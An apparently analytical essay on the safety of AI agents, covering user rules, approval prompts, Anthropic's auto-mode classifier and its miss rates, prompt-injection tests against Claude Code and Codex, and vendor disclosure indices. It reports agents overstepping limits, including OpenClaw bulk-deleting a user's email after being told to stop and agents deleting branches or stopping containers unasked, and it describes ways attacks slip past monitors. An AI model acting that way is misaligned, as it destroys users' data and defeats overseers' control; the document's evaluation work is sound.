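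Dots also let users write their own rules, but users can only write rules against problems they foresee. On 4 December 2026, two days after OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers on its cheaper Plus plan, Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose* suggested a starting set. Its author would let an agent look for a better deal on an internet bill, but not sign up with the new provider. Many people would probably agree with that limit once they heard it, but few would think of it while setting up a new app. Organizations get more help at the start, since OpenAI leaves Dots off for its Enterprise customers until an administrator turns them on.

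Safety advice can conflict with what makes the product attractive. For ChatGPT agent, an earlier product, OpenAI recommends turning on only the apps a task needs and avoiding open-ended requests such as "Check my email and handle everything." Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* notes that OpenAI leaves the trade-off to users when they decide what to share. But people want a personal agent so they can make vague requests. Meta advertises that people just tell Muse what needs doing. A user who followed all of OpenAI's advice would be safer, but would have to do much of the planning that the agent was supposed to take over.

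Some of Muse's protections need no attention from the user. Link, which Stripe runs, covers damaged or lost items and offers free returns on eligible purchases. More than a million businesses accept Link directly. For purchases elsewhere, Stripe issues a card number that works once and only for the purchase the user approved, so a shop that steals the number can't use it again. Free returns also limit the cost of a mistaken approval, but they don't help with an email that should not have been sent.

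How Meta earns money from Muse affects how many prompts it will want. According to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, plans to fund the agent by taking a cut of transactions. Each prompt that leads a shopper to decide against a purchase would then cost Meta some revenue. Meta would also lose money from unwanted purchases if they led to returns or made people leave, but it would lose little from a purchase that the user slightly regretted and kept.

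Meta doesn't charge separately for these protections. Muse has a free tier and subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month, which Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, told Axios help cover the computing costs of heavy users. Meta evidently thinks consumers care about protection when they choose an agent. SiliconANGLE, a technology news site, reports that Meta is trying to set Muse apart mainly through privacy and security, though the company's reputation may make consumers hard to convince. Including protection in the free tier makes sense if people who don't trust the agent won't connect their accounts. But it also means Muse's subscription sales don't measure how much people would pay for protection.

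Meta has announced Muse Confidential VM, a feature due by the end of 2026 that will encrypt the agent's whole workspace with a key that only the user holds, so that not even Meta can read it. If Meta charged extra for it, the number of subscribers would show how many people value that privacy at more than the price.

### What the spread of OpenClaw suggests

OpenClaw, the open-source agent that Microsoft helps employers block, can connect many programs and devices and works with far less supervision than a chatbot. It became popular enough to influence much larger companies. OpenAI supports the project, according to Reuters' *Meta Plans Personalized Agentic AI Assistants for Users*, and Meta set out to develop a similar product.

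OpenClaw's most famous accident happened to someone who knew more about AI than almost any consumer. Summer Yue, who works on AI at Meta, had given the agent access to her email. In February 2026 it began deleting her messages in bulk and carried on after she told it to stop, according to *Ensuring proper AI security controls* (Lambert, 2026). (Axios describes the loss as files from her Mac.) Knowing about a risk in general evidently doesn't stop people from taking it when the tool is useful.

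OpenClaw's popularity shows that some people want a capable agent enough to accept serious risk. It is weaker evidence that they don't want protection, because they could only choose from what was available. Someone who would have paid for a safer agent would still install a risky one if no other agent could sort out their inbox. OpenClaw's popularity also doesn't reflect the people who decided against it, and those who install an open-source agent are probably more technical and more tolerant of risk than the public. Meta responded to OpenClaw by offering similar abilities together with Sentinel and a list of past actions, which suggests it did not expect most people to accept OpenClaw's risks.

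### What people would pay for safer apps

Older experiments on phone apps and shopping offer some indirect evidence on how people value protection. In 2012, Android phones showed users a list of permissions before installing each app. For *Android Permissions* (2012), Adrienne Porter Felt, Elizabeth Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online and observed another 25 in a laboratory. Only 17% paid attention to the permissions when installing an app. Just 3% of those surveyed correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions meant, so most people would have had trouble using the list even if they had read it.

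A better layout led people to give permissions more weight. In *Choice Architecture and Smartphone Privacy* (2012), Serge Egelman, Felt and David Wagner asked people to choose among apps that did similar things but requested different permissions. When participants saw the permissions side by side, a quarter said they would pay $1.50 more for the app that requested the fewest. In a second experiment, participants judged one app at a time, as they would in a real app store, and the permissions had much less influence. Nobody had to pay the $1.50, so the first result may overstate what people would pay, but the comparison between the two experiments doesn't depend on the exact amount.

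People's choices also depend on what they start with. For *What Is Privacy Worth?* (2013), Alessandro Acquisti, Leslie John and George Loewenstein gave some shoppers a real $10 gift card that was anonymous, and others a $12 card that let the researchers link purchases to the shopper's name. When offered a swap, about half of those with the anonymous card kept it, but only about a tenth of those with the $12 card gave up $2 to become anonymous. An agent's default settings could have a similar effect. A person whose agent can only read email at first might refuse to let it send messages, while someone whose agent starts with full access might never restrict it.

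Prompts can also fail to address what people care about. In *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), Primal Wijesekera, Arjun Baokar and colleagues recorded how apps used sensitive data on 36 people's phones, then asked the owners about particular occasions. Four fifths wanted to block at least one request, and on average they wanted to block more than a third. They often objected to when or why an app requested the data, which a general permission granted at installation could not take into account.

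These studies concern privacy more than accidents, and their participants had never used an AI agent. If anything, people probably pay less attention to an agent's questions, since an agent may ask one every few minutes, whereas an app's installation screen appeared once.

### Indifference or a bad form of protection

Many users behave as if they don't care much about protection. They approve nearly everything, write rules that let almost any command through, and start a quarter of their sessions with no permission prompts. Some of them probably don't care much, such as a developer who is experimenting on an empty virtual machine and has little to protect. An employee may care about the company's database, but not enough to review a hundred prompts a day to protect it.

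A better explanation for most of the evidence is that people value protection but can't judge it and dislike the form it takes. The same developers who approve 97% of commands send back two plans in five. Phone users who ignored a list of permissions were willing to pay for an app with fewer permissions once they could compare apps. Both groups were more careful when they could understand the choice and easily change their minds. Approval prompts usually meet neither condition, because they interrupt the work and require the user to know what a technical command will do.

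The evidence for this second explanation has gaps. People reject plans mainly to get better work, the $1.50 was hypothetical, and someone who dislikes prompts may not pay much for an alternative. Still, the evidence suggests that turning off prompts is a poor measure of how much people want to be safe, and that individuals may well accept protections that don't interrupt them, such as single-use cards or narrow access from the start.

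Anthropic has created a natural test of whether users turn protections off because they don't care about protection or because they dislike the prompts. When it made the automated check the default in August 2026, it began asking some users who had chosen another default whether they wanted to switch. For people who had chosen bypass mode, the check offers more protection with few interruptions. Those who only disliked the prompts therefore have a good reason to accept, while those who don't care about protection have none. The number still using the check a few months later would be much more informative than the number who accept, which would be misleading because some users will approve this prompt out of habit too.

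## Why vendors replace approval prompts with automated checks

A vendor that replaces approval prompts with an automated check has to run a second model to review the agent's commands, which its users had been doing for free. When a harmful command gets through, the vendor's own product has approved it. Anthropic nevertheless made its check, called auto mode, the default for many Claude Code customers in August 2026. OpenAI and Cursor offer similar checks, both called Auto-review.

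### One command in auto mode

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* adapts an example from the company's log of its agents' mistakes. A developer asks Claude Code to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a program, and teams usually keep branches both on their own computers and on a shared server. The agent lists the server's branches, picks those that look old, and prepares a command to delete them all.

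Claude Code first compares the command with the user's existing rules. A deny rule would block it, and a narrow allow rule would let it run with no further check. Git, the program that manages branches, deletes them from a server with its "push" command, so a developer who had allowed all push commands would lose the branches before the second model could check the command. The broadest allow rules, such as one for anything run through Python, have no effect while auto mode is on.

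If no rule applies, the agent can generally read files and edit those in the project folder without review. Other actions, including this deletion, go to the second model, the classifier. Anthropic says the classifier is Claude Sonnet 5 by default.

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans toward blocking. If the first stage would block a command, the second analyzes it in more depth and may allow it. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages it has read. Anthropic leaves these out because the agent's explanations might lead the classifier to a bad decision, and a web page might contain an attacker's instructions. The drawback is that the classifier sometimes can't determine whether the agent looked up the name of the item it is trying to delete or made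 it up.

In this example the classifier should block the command, because the developer may have meant only the branches on the laptop. The agent then receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way rather than work around the block. It could delete only the local branches, or list the old ones on the server and ask which to delete. The developer can also name the branches to delete in a message, or approve the command from a list of recently blocked commands.

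Approval prompts return after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session, and the developer can restart auto mode by approving the prompted command. Users can't change these limits. When an agent runs unattended, nobody can answer a prompt. Anthropic originally ended such runs at the limit, but according to its current documentation, the agent continues without the blocked action.

### Strictness and interruptions

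A stricter check would catch more dangerous commands but would also block more harmless ones. Anthropic tested its full check and the first stage alone on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents. The first stage alone would have wrongly blocked about 850 of them, and the full check about 40. Anthropic also tested both on 52 real cases in which an agent, trying to help, had gone further than the user had authorized. The first stage alone missed 6.6% of these, and the full check missed 17%. Anthropic accepted about five more misses among the 52 dangerous actions in exchange for 95% fewer false alarms.

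In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorized by the user. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change does not authorize the agent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on what the automated check replaces. Anthropic considers the check a large improvement for people who use bypass mode, but "arguably a regression" for those who read every prompt carefully. Anthropic later made the check the default for both groups, partly because of an experiment on how carefully people read prompts.

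### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a dedicated workspace. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval prompt. The command never ran, but the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

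The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The table shows how often the two agreed. Anthropic published the two figures for disagreement, and the two for agreement can be calculated from its totals.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

Together, the classifier and the testers would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers caught about 5% of what the classifier missed. So also asking people to approve every command would add very little, at least if they read prompts the way these testers did.

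Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue explains only some of the missed commands, because even fresh testers approved about five dangerous commands in six. Some may not have understood the command, and others may not have cared what happened in a workspace that wasn't theirs.

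The artificial workspace makes it hard to apply the 13.6% to ordinary work. A developer whose customers' records are at stake would probably read more carefully. But people also tend to take more care when they know someone is evaluating them, and a few hours of testing can't reproduce the habits that developers form over months.

Each tester also saw only one planted command, so the result can't show whether a few testers read every prompt or most read one now and then. An employer would want to know, because if only a few read every prompt, it could give them the risky work.

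The planted command may also have been easier for the classifier to catch than a real mistake. It was clearly dangerous, and if it had little to do with the task, comparing it with the user's request would have made the mismatch obvious. The 52 real cases are a harder test because the harmful actions arose from the tasks themselves. The classifier missed 17% of them, compared with 11% for the planted command, although 52 cases are too few to measure the difference precisely.

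Even an 11% miss rate can let many dangerous commands through if an agent issues enough commands. Suppose a developer's agent issues 100 commands a day for review, and one in 10,000 is dangerous. A reviewer as careless as the average tester would let a dangerous command through about every 116 working days, and the classifier would do so about every 900. But developers may well give more work to an agent that doesn't interrupt them. If the agent issued eight times as many commands, the classifier would let through about as many dangerous ones as the reviewer did before.

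OpenAI's check has a similar weakness. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that it stopped 90.3% of the invented cases in which an agent went too far. The two companies used different cases, so the figures don't show which check is better.

A vendor can improve a classifier for all its customers at once, but it can't do the same for the attention they give to approval prompts. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set that had succeeded. Anthropic strengthened its classifier, mainly by giving it more information, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then tried attacks Anthropic had not seen, and the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed. Across both sets, the miss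 rate fell from 12% to 7%. These attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so the 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in everyday use.

### The comparison with Codex

Anthropic also paid an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to compare Claude Code with OpenAI's Codex. The test covered prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page. Trajectory Labs withheld its 72 scenarios from Anthropic and ran each one ten times. No attack succeeded against Claude Code in auto mode, while about 6% succeeded against Codex with Auto-review.

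Most of that difference came from the models. Even in bypass mode, fewer than one attack in a thousand succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. About 19% of the attacks succeeded against Codex without its check, and the check stopped roughly two thirds of those. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the Claude models resisted these attacks better, but it provides little evidence about which company has the better check.

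The test also left out the safeguards in both companies' browser extensions, because Trajectory Labs used its own connection to the browser. The results are already old. The test used Codex 0.144.5, and Anthropic notes that OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the comparison. By 18 November 2026, Codex had reached version 0.170.0, according to Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes*.

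Willison describes an attack that might get past any check of this kind. A software package's instructions tell the agent to download files with a helper program before running the tests, and the program steals the user's data. The command looks like an ordinary part of the job. Willison would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm. Such limits work even when nobody recognizes the attack, but someone has to set them up, and they can interfere with the agent's work.

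### What the vendors gain

The best-documented motives are fewer interruptions and longer runs. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which announced the feature in March 2026, says that approval prompts prevent users from starting a large task and walking away. In August the company added that auto mode makes it more practical to leave models built for long tasks, such as Claude Opus 5, running for hours. Trębacz and colleagues make the same argument for Codex. In their illustration of an agent taking 10,000 actions, Auto-review reduces the number that need a person's approval from 720 to three.

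OpenAI and Cursor also present the change as a safety measure. Trębacz and colleagues report that frustrated users gave Codex full access to their computers or wrote rules that allowed almost anything. One user had a rule that always let Codex start another copy of itself without restrictions. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak give both productivity and safety reasons for Cursor's check: agents are more productive when they don't keep stopping, and people who see too many prompts stop reading them.

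Vendors may want more paid usage, though none of these companies gives that as a reason. An agent that works through the night uses more computing than one that stops to wait for approval. Anthropic charges Enterprise customers for all their usage, so it earns more when their agents run longer. But it first changed the default for plans that include some usage in the price, where longer runs cost Anthropic money unless customers reach their limits and upgrade. Extra usage fees were therefore probably not the immediate aim.

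Anthropic documents harm that the check has prevented within the company. In one case, an agent tried to stop processes in about 2,000 containers (small isolated environments for running software) and had lined up deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. Vendors very plausibly also want to avoid bad publicity, though this motive is inferred. After the PocketOS deletion, TechSpot's headline named Claude, although the agent was Cursor's product.

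Anthropic also uses the check to compete. It published the Codex comparison in the announcement of the new default, where customers choosing between the two products would see it. We can only infer whether Anthropic built the check partly to compete or just made good use of the results.

All three vendors say they care about safety. Their use of their own agents is better evidence, because a company that uses an agent on its own systems bears most of the loss from a mistake. Willison reports that Anthropic's staff told an audience that almost everyone at the company uses auto mode. At OpenAI, Auto-review accounted for most use of the Codex desktop app by April 2026, measured by the amount of text processed. But OpenAI (2026) describes combining Auto-review with a compulsory sandbox, a list of approved internet addresses and detailed logs, and a small customer may have none of these additional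 safeguards.

These motives mostly support the same decision, so it is hard to tell how much each one matters. They conflict over how strict the check should be, and Anthropic chose fewer interruptions over catching more dangerous commands. That doesn't prove it valued convenience more than safety, because a check that raised twenty times as many false alarms might have driven users back to bypass mode.

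### Who gets the check by default

Many users never change a default setting, so changing the default can have more effect than adding an option. Anthropic changed Claude Code's default in steps, first offering auto mode to Team customers as an opt-in early version, with Enterprise customers next. Auto mode later reached Pro, a plan for individuals (Anthropic, *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026*, 2026). On 7 August Anthropic announced that new sessions on its individual and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. People who had already chosen another default kept it, as did teams whose administrator had set one.

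Anthropic stopped charging these customers for the check on the day of the announcement. The check uses a small amount of extra computing for each action it reviews, and bypass mode uses none, so charging for the check would have made bypass mode, the less safe setting, slightly cheaper. Anthropic doesn't give this as its reason. Removing the charge also made the new default easier to accept, because customers weren't paying for a feature they hadn't asked for.

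Enterprise customers and companies that get Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft kept approval prompts as the default for longer because Anthropic wanted to give their administrators time to review the change. A large company may also have approved the purchase of Claude Code on the understanding that employees would confirm each command, and it can cancel thousands of seats at once if Anthropic changes that without warning. Team customers, who may have no security staff, got a week's notice.

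According to Anthropic, Claude Code 2.1.283 and later now start interactive sessions in auto mode in both the terminal and the code editor VS Code, on every cloud provider and every plan, including company plans. Organizations using the configuration for US health-privacy law are still an exception, and any administrator can choose another default or turn auto mode off. In October, Anthropic also began making auto mode the default in most of its other Claude apps, and promised to email Enterprise administrators before their organizations switched.

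Business customers may still pay for some checks. In August Anthropic planned to drop this charge within about a month. According to its current documentation, separate requests to the classifier count toward usage on Enterprise and cloud accounts. However, Anthropic has been moving the review into the same request that runs the agent, and those sessions have no separate request to charge for.

According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex instead sends approval requests to the user by default, and Auto-review can add to a customer's usage. OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese version of its permissions guide, says desktop app users must turn Auto-review on in the settings before they can select it. One likely reason for this default is that Codex needs fewer prompts, since it starts in a sandbox with no internet access and asks only when the agent tries to act outside it. In the illustration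 by Trębacz and colleagues, the agent carries out 93% of its actions inside the sandbox without asking.

Cursor promotes its automated check more strongly. According to Cursor's *Run Modes*, the company stopped offering new users a mode called Ask Every Time on 22 May 2026, and a week later introduced Auto-review as the "recommended default". New users can still get a prompt each time by choosing the Allowlist mode and leaving the list of approved actions empty. Cursor also says that terminal commands need approval by default, so Auto-review may be a recommendation rather than the actual default.

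| | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual starting point | Automated check | Sandbox, with prompts for actions outside it | Automated check recommended |
| Cost of the check | No charge on individual and Team plans; some charges on company accounts | Can add to usage | No extra charge |
| After a block | Agent tries another way; prompts return after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session | Agent tries another way; its turn ends after three blocks in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews | Agent tries another way or asks the user |
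| What administrators can do | Set the default or turn the check off | Restrict who or what reviews requests | Choose which modes employees may use |

According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a Codex user can approve one retry of a blocked action, but the automated check reviews the action again and may still refuse it.

A vendor that doesn't charge for the check has a reason to run it on a cheap model. Cursor uses small models, mainly Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at spotting risks and at working out what the user wanted, though the small ones may be good enough. Customers will notice a slow or expensive check much sooner than one that misses a few more dangerous commands.

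Cursor also used a pre-ticked box to move existing users to Auto-review. In *Run mode not respected*, a complaint on Cursor's forum, Paul_Boudreaux describes choosing Allowlist and then getting an approval prompt with "Enable Auto-review" already ticked. Approving that one command switched the setting for all later work. Cursor called the box "an intentional nudge" but conceded that it was not clear enough about consent. If Auto-review is safer than most people's own responses to prompts, the nudge probably protects many of them. But Paul_Boudreaux had deliberately chosen a stricter setting, and a person who approves prompts out of habit would accept the change without noticing.

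Vendors promise much less in their documentation than their publicity might suggest. Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode* calls the check "best-effort convenience, not a security boundary", and Snowflake, a data company, gives a similar warning about its own coding agent in *Permission modes*. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That is sensible advice, but users must notice which changes are high-stakes without the prompts that might have alerted them.

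## What buyers can verify about a vendor's claims

Customers can see an approval prompt, but they can't tell how many dangerous commands an automated check misses or whether a sandbox would withstand an attack. Anthropic measured its own check on 10,000 real actions and had outside companies attack it. Most customers can't run similar tests, so they have to decide how much to trust the vendor.

### Two sandboxes at the same price

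*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) explains how a market can fail when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't, using the example of used cars. Buyers can't tell the good cars from the bad ones (lemons), so all of them sell at the same price. That price is too low for owners of good cars, who keep them. The cars still on sale are then worse on average, so buyers offer less, and more owners withdraw theirs.

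In Akerlof's numerical version, cars range evenly in quality from 0 to 2, and each is worth 1.5 times as much to a buyer as to its owner. At a price of 1, only owners who value their cars at less than 1 will sell. Those cars are worth 0.5 on average to their owners and 0.75 to buyers, so nobody pays 1. The same thing happens at every other price, so no cars are sold, although every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

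Something similar can happen with sandboxes. Suppose the customer from the earlier example, who expects to lose $10,000 a year to an agent's mistakes, is comparing two vendors that both promise secure isolation on their websites.

| Per customer per year | Good sandbox | Weak sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the expected loss it prevents | 50% | 10% |
| Value to the customer | $5,000 | $1,000 |
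| Cost to the vendor | $3,500 | $500 |

A customer who thinks either sandbox equally likely will pay the average value, $3,000. The vendor with the good sandbox then loses $500 on each customer, while the vendor with the weak one earns $2,500. The first vendor can leave the market or switch to the weak sandbox. Once customers realize only weak sandboxes are left, they pay no more than $1,000. The customer and vendor are then better off by a total of only $500 a year, instead of the $1,500 they would have gained from the good sandbox.

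A vendor would recover the cost of the good sandbox if customers thought they had at least a 62.5% chance of getting one. Even then, the vendor could save $3,000 per customer by quietly switching to the weak sandbox, and could keep charging the same price until customers found out.

The argument is weaker for a vendor with so many customers that a good sandbox costs only about a dollar per customer, which a price of $3,000 easily covers. It applies better to protection that costs the vendor money with each use, such as running an automated check on a more powerful model.

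Buyers of agents are less likely to discover faults than buyers of cars, who usually find them fairly soon. If each customer without a sandbox has a 2% chance of an accident per year, about 98 out of 100 will go the year without one. Some vendors may not know how good their sandboxes are either. Akerlof notes that trade can go ahead when both sides are equally uncertain, but a vendor in that position has little financial reason to find out.

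Akerlof describes several ways markets cope when buyers can't judge quality themselves. A guarantee makes the seller bear the risk. A brand name lets disappointed customers retaliate by no longer buying from the company. Licences and certificates let buyers rely on someone else's inspection. Brand names probably matter to the UK businesses that don't worry much about security and buy from established companies, but they don't help a new vendor with a better sandbox.

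A good vendor could also publish its evidence. If buyers could check that evidence, the best vendor would publish so it could charge more than the average price, and the next best would follow to avoid being grouped with the rest. Eventually only the worst vendors would stay silent, and buyers would infer from a vendor's silence that it was one of them. This works only if publishing is cheap and buyers notice who hasn't done it.

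### What vendors publish

The AI Agent Index shows how far vendors are from that outcome. For each of 30 products, Staufer and colleagues checked whether 45 pieces of information were public on 31 December 2025. Eight of the 45 concern safety. The University of Cambridge's February 2026 press release, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, lists them as guardrails, sandboxing, risk evaluation, safety evaluations, outside testing, benchmarks, rewards for reporting bugs, and known incidents.

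Of the 240 safety entries, 135 (56%) are empty. The whole index has 227 empty entries out of 1,350. If both totals count empty entries in the same way, only about 8% of entries outside the safety section are empty. Claude Code is the only product with information in all eight safety fields. The products from Moonshot AI and Manus each have information in one.

Only four products have their own system card, a document in which the developer reports its safety tests: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Many other vendors rely on the card for the underlying model, which is much less useful to a buyer because a model that behaves well in a chat may behave differently when it has a company's passwords and can run commands. AI Agent Index's *Further Details* counts 13 products with the highest levels of autonomy, and only these four have published safety evaluations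 of the agent itself.

The index covers three types of product.

| | Chat agents | Browser agents | Enterprise agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of products | 12 | 5 | 13 |
| Example | Claude Code | Perplexity Comet | HubSpot Breeze |
| Empty safety entries | 42 of 96 (44%) | 24 of 40 (60%) | 69 of 104 (66%) |
| How they usually work | Many wait for the user between steps | They mostly act alone once the user has given a task | Staff design the agent, then events such as a new email start it |

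Chat agents do best partly because the group includes products from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which build their own models and already publish safety tests. The order of the other two types is less certain. In the February press release, browser agents were slightly worse than enterprise agents, at 64% and 63%, but the paper now reverses that order. There are only five browser agents, so a few entries make a visible difference.

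The lack of information about browser agents is worrying because they have so much freedom. Comet carries out tasks without the approval steps that ChatGPT Agent has for sensitive operations. Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation, outside test or sandbox documentation for Comet, although security researchers had shown in 2025 that malicious web pages could give it commands.

Enterprise vendors tend to treat safety mainly as a matter of compliance and data security. Across the whole index, only five products lack a documented compliance standard, while 25 have no published internal safety results. HubSpot reports that a company called PacketLabs ran a penetration test (an authorized attempt to break in) on Breeze, but it gives no method or results, so customers can't tell whether the attempt succeeded.

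Staufer calls the pattern a weaker form of "safety washing", because vendors publicize their agents' abilities and say little about the risks. The contrast looks smaller in the index's own figures, at least for test results. Vendors have published capability benchmarks for nine products and internal safety results for five.

An empty entry doesn't mean the product lacks the feature. Staufer and colleagues read public documents and sometimes tried the products, but they didn't test whether the safeguards worked. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four sent substantive comments. A bank could probably fill many of the gaps with its security questionnaire, but a small firm that signs up online has only the public information.

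### Scores for 100 agents

Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov (2026), in *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security*, went further and scored 100 products on how well their defences match their risks. Each product gets three scores:

- Attack surface, from 1 to 10, measures how easily an attacker could take control of the agent. It combines ten factors, such as whether the agent reads outside documents and whether it can run commands.
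- Blast radius, also from 1 to 10, measures how much damage the agent could do under an attacker's control.
- Defence, from 0 to 15, gives up to three points each for filtering what the agent reads, isolating it, controlling its actions, filtering what it sends out, and monitoring it.

The best-known result comes from dividing the products by attack surface and defence.

| | Defence below 7 | Defence of 7 or more |
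|---|---|---|
| Attack surface of 5 or more | 40% | 11% |
| Attack surface below 5 | 16% | 33% |

Neelou and colleagues describe 11% of products as both capable and well defended. Overall, 44% meet the study's standard for defence, a threshold set at less than half the available points. Two thirds of the products with a small attack surface reach that threshold, compared with about a fifth of those with a large one.

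"Capable" here means having a large attack surface, which is not quite what a buyer would mean by the word. An agent's attack-surface score rises when it reads more sources or uses more tools, but also when researchers publish a weakness in it. The cutoff for "capable" also matters a great deal, because any product that can read private data, take in untrusted content and send information out scores at least 4.8, which is only 0.2 points below the cutoff, and 98% of the products can do all three. Several well-defended tools for managing computer infrastructure narrowly missed it.

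Adversa AI, the security company that runs the project, publishes its scoring rules, which explain the other headline figures. Only default settings count, so a sandbox that customers have to turn on earns nothing. If users can bypass the approval system in one step, or save permanent allow rules, the product gets at most one point for controlling actions. The score also depends on the evidence. A defence can earn up to three points if outsiders can check it, for example in published research or open code, up to two if the vendor describes it in technical detail, and only one if its existence can only be inferred from the product's design.

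The finding that 83% of claimed defences are not publicly verifiable means that outside evidence supports only 17% of the credit products received for their defences. Isolation is among the defences with the least outside evidence. Defences that can't be publicly verified may still work. In Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026), Neelou explains that confidential vendor documents don't count as evidence. A large company that reads those documents under a confidentiality agreement can verify more than the figure suggests, although it still has to trust what the vendor wrote.

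Neelou and colleagues found that 37% of the products had good logging but scored poorly on the four factors that prevent or limit harm. They also found that 38% of the products can complete an irreversible action before any monitoring could plausibly react.

Buyers should be wary of the single overall score that the project also publishes. With A for attack surface, B for blast radius and D for defence, the formula is:

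B × (A × D/7 + 5) / (A + 5)

A product with an attack surface of 6, a blast radius of 6 and a weak defence score of 3 gets about 4.1, which is medium risk in the scoring guide. If the product becomes able to do more damage, raising its blast radius to 8, and nothing else changes, its score improves to 5.5, or low risk. Adversa AI intends the formula to reward capability, but a buyer who wants to avoid accidents would do better to compare the three separate scores. The 11%, 37% and 83% figures don't depend on this formula.

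All three authors list an affiliation with Adversa AI, and a security company benefits if buyers think agents are poorly defended. People from Cisco, CrowdStrike and NIST also contributed. The scoring rules are public, so anyone can check the arithmetic, but the judgments behind the scores are harder to check. AI models collect the evidence, score each product and flag some results for people to review. People also approve the final list. Like Staufer and colleagues, the project relied on public documents and didn't test the products by attacking them.

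### Consumer and enterprise products

The two projects seem to disagree about enterprise agents. Staufer and colleagues found built-in guardrails more often in consumer products and found the largest share of missing safety information in enterprise products. Neelou and colleagues found the strongest defences in two types of enterprise product: assistants inside office software and agents that run standard business processes such as customer support.

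The index records whether a vendor has published safety information, including evaluations and outside tests, while the Quadrant's defence score measures the controls around the agent. Many of those controls existed before the vendor added AI. For example, business software has long had user roles, approval steps and separation between customers' data. An agent inside that software inherits these controls, even if the vendor has never published a safety test of the agent.

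HubSpot Breeze limits its agents through user roles and tool permissions. By default, the agents need approval for actions, although agents that start automatically can run without it. These controls are real, but the customer configures them, and outsiders can't see how the agent performed when PacketLabs attacked it.

Claude Code has the fullest safety information in the index, but Neelou and colleagues rank coding agents as one of the two worst-defended types of product. Coding agents can run commands on a computer that may hold credentials with broad access, and disclosing this danger does not raise a product's defence score.

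"Enterprise" also covers different kinds of products. The index's enterprise group includes Zapier and n8n, which customers use to build their own automations. In the Quadrant, such tools are a separate group with limited defences, because the vendor can't control what each customer builds. The two projects therefore largely agree about tools for building agents, but results for these tools may not apply to office assistants, or vice versa.

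The way customers configure a product limits what buyers can learn from either project. Neelou and colleagues advise buyers to score a product twice, once as the vendor ships it and once as their own company has set it up. A purchasing team may approve a product after a demonstration with every control turned on, and the finance department may later run it with half of them off.

### What a certificate covers

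A certificate can help because one inspection serves many customers. Staufer and colleagues found that vendors of AI agents document several general standards, including SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001. AIUC-1 is newer and is specific to agents. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* compares the scope and governance of all three, and Adversa AI's method page describes what each one covers.

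| Certificate | What it examines | Who does the work | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type II | A company's general controls over security, availability and privacy, over 6 to 12 months | Auditors working under the rules of the AICPA, the US accountants' association | Whether the agent resists attacks |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How a company manages the risks of its AI | An accredited certification body | What a particular agent can do |
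| AIUC-1 | More than 50 controls for AI agents, with attack tests every quarter | The company AIUC tests the agent; an auditor it has accredited reviews the evidence | Agents, tools and data that the vendor left out |

A buyer can learn from the first two that a vendor removes former employees' access promptly or has someone responsible for AI risk, but a company with excellent procedures could still ship an agent with no sandbox. ISO/IEC 42001 has the more developed system for overseeing certifiers. iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* describes a separate standard on the competence and impartiality of the bodies that grant ISO/IEC 42001 certification.

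AIUC-1, which the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in 2025, comes closest to examining safety and permission features. According to a June 2026 guide from the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC first helps the vendor fix any gaps, then tests the agent for problems such as prompt injection, leaked data and unsafe use of tools. An auditor then reviews the evidence. Sensiba, which does these audits, says that the auditor reviews the product's code, settings and logs, and that the agent faces thousands of hostile prompts.

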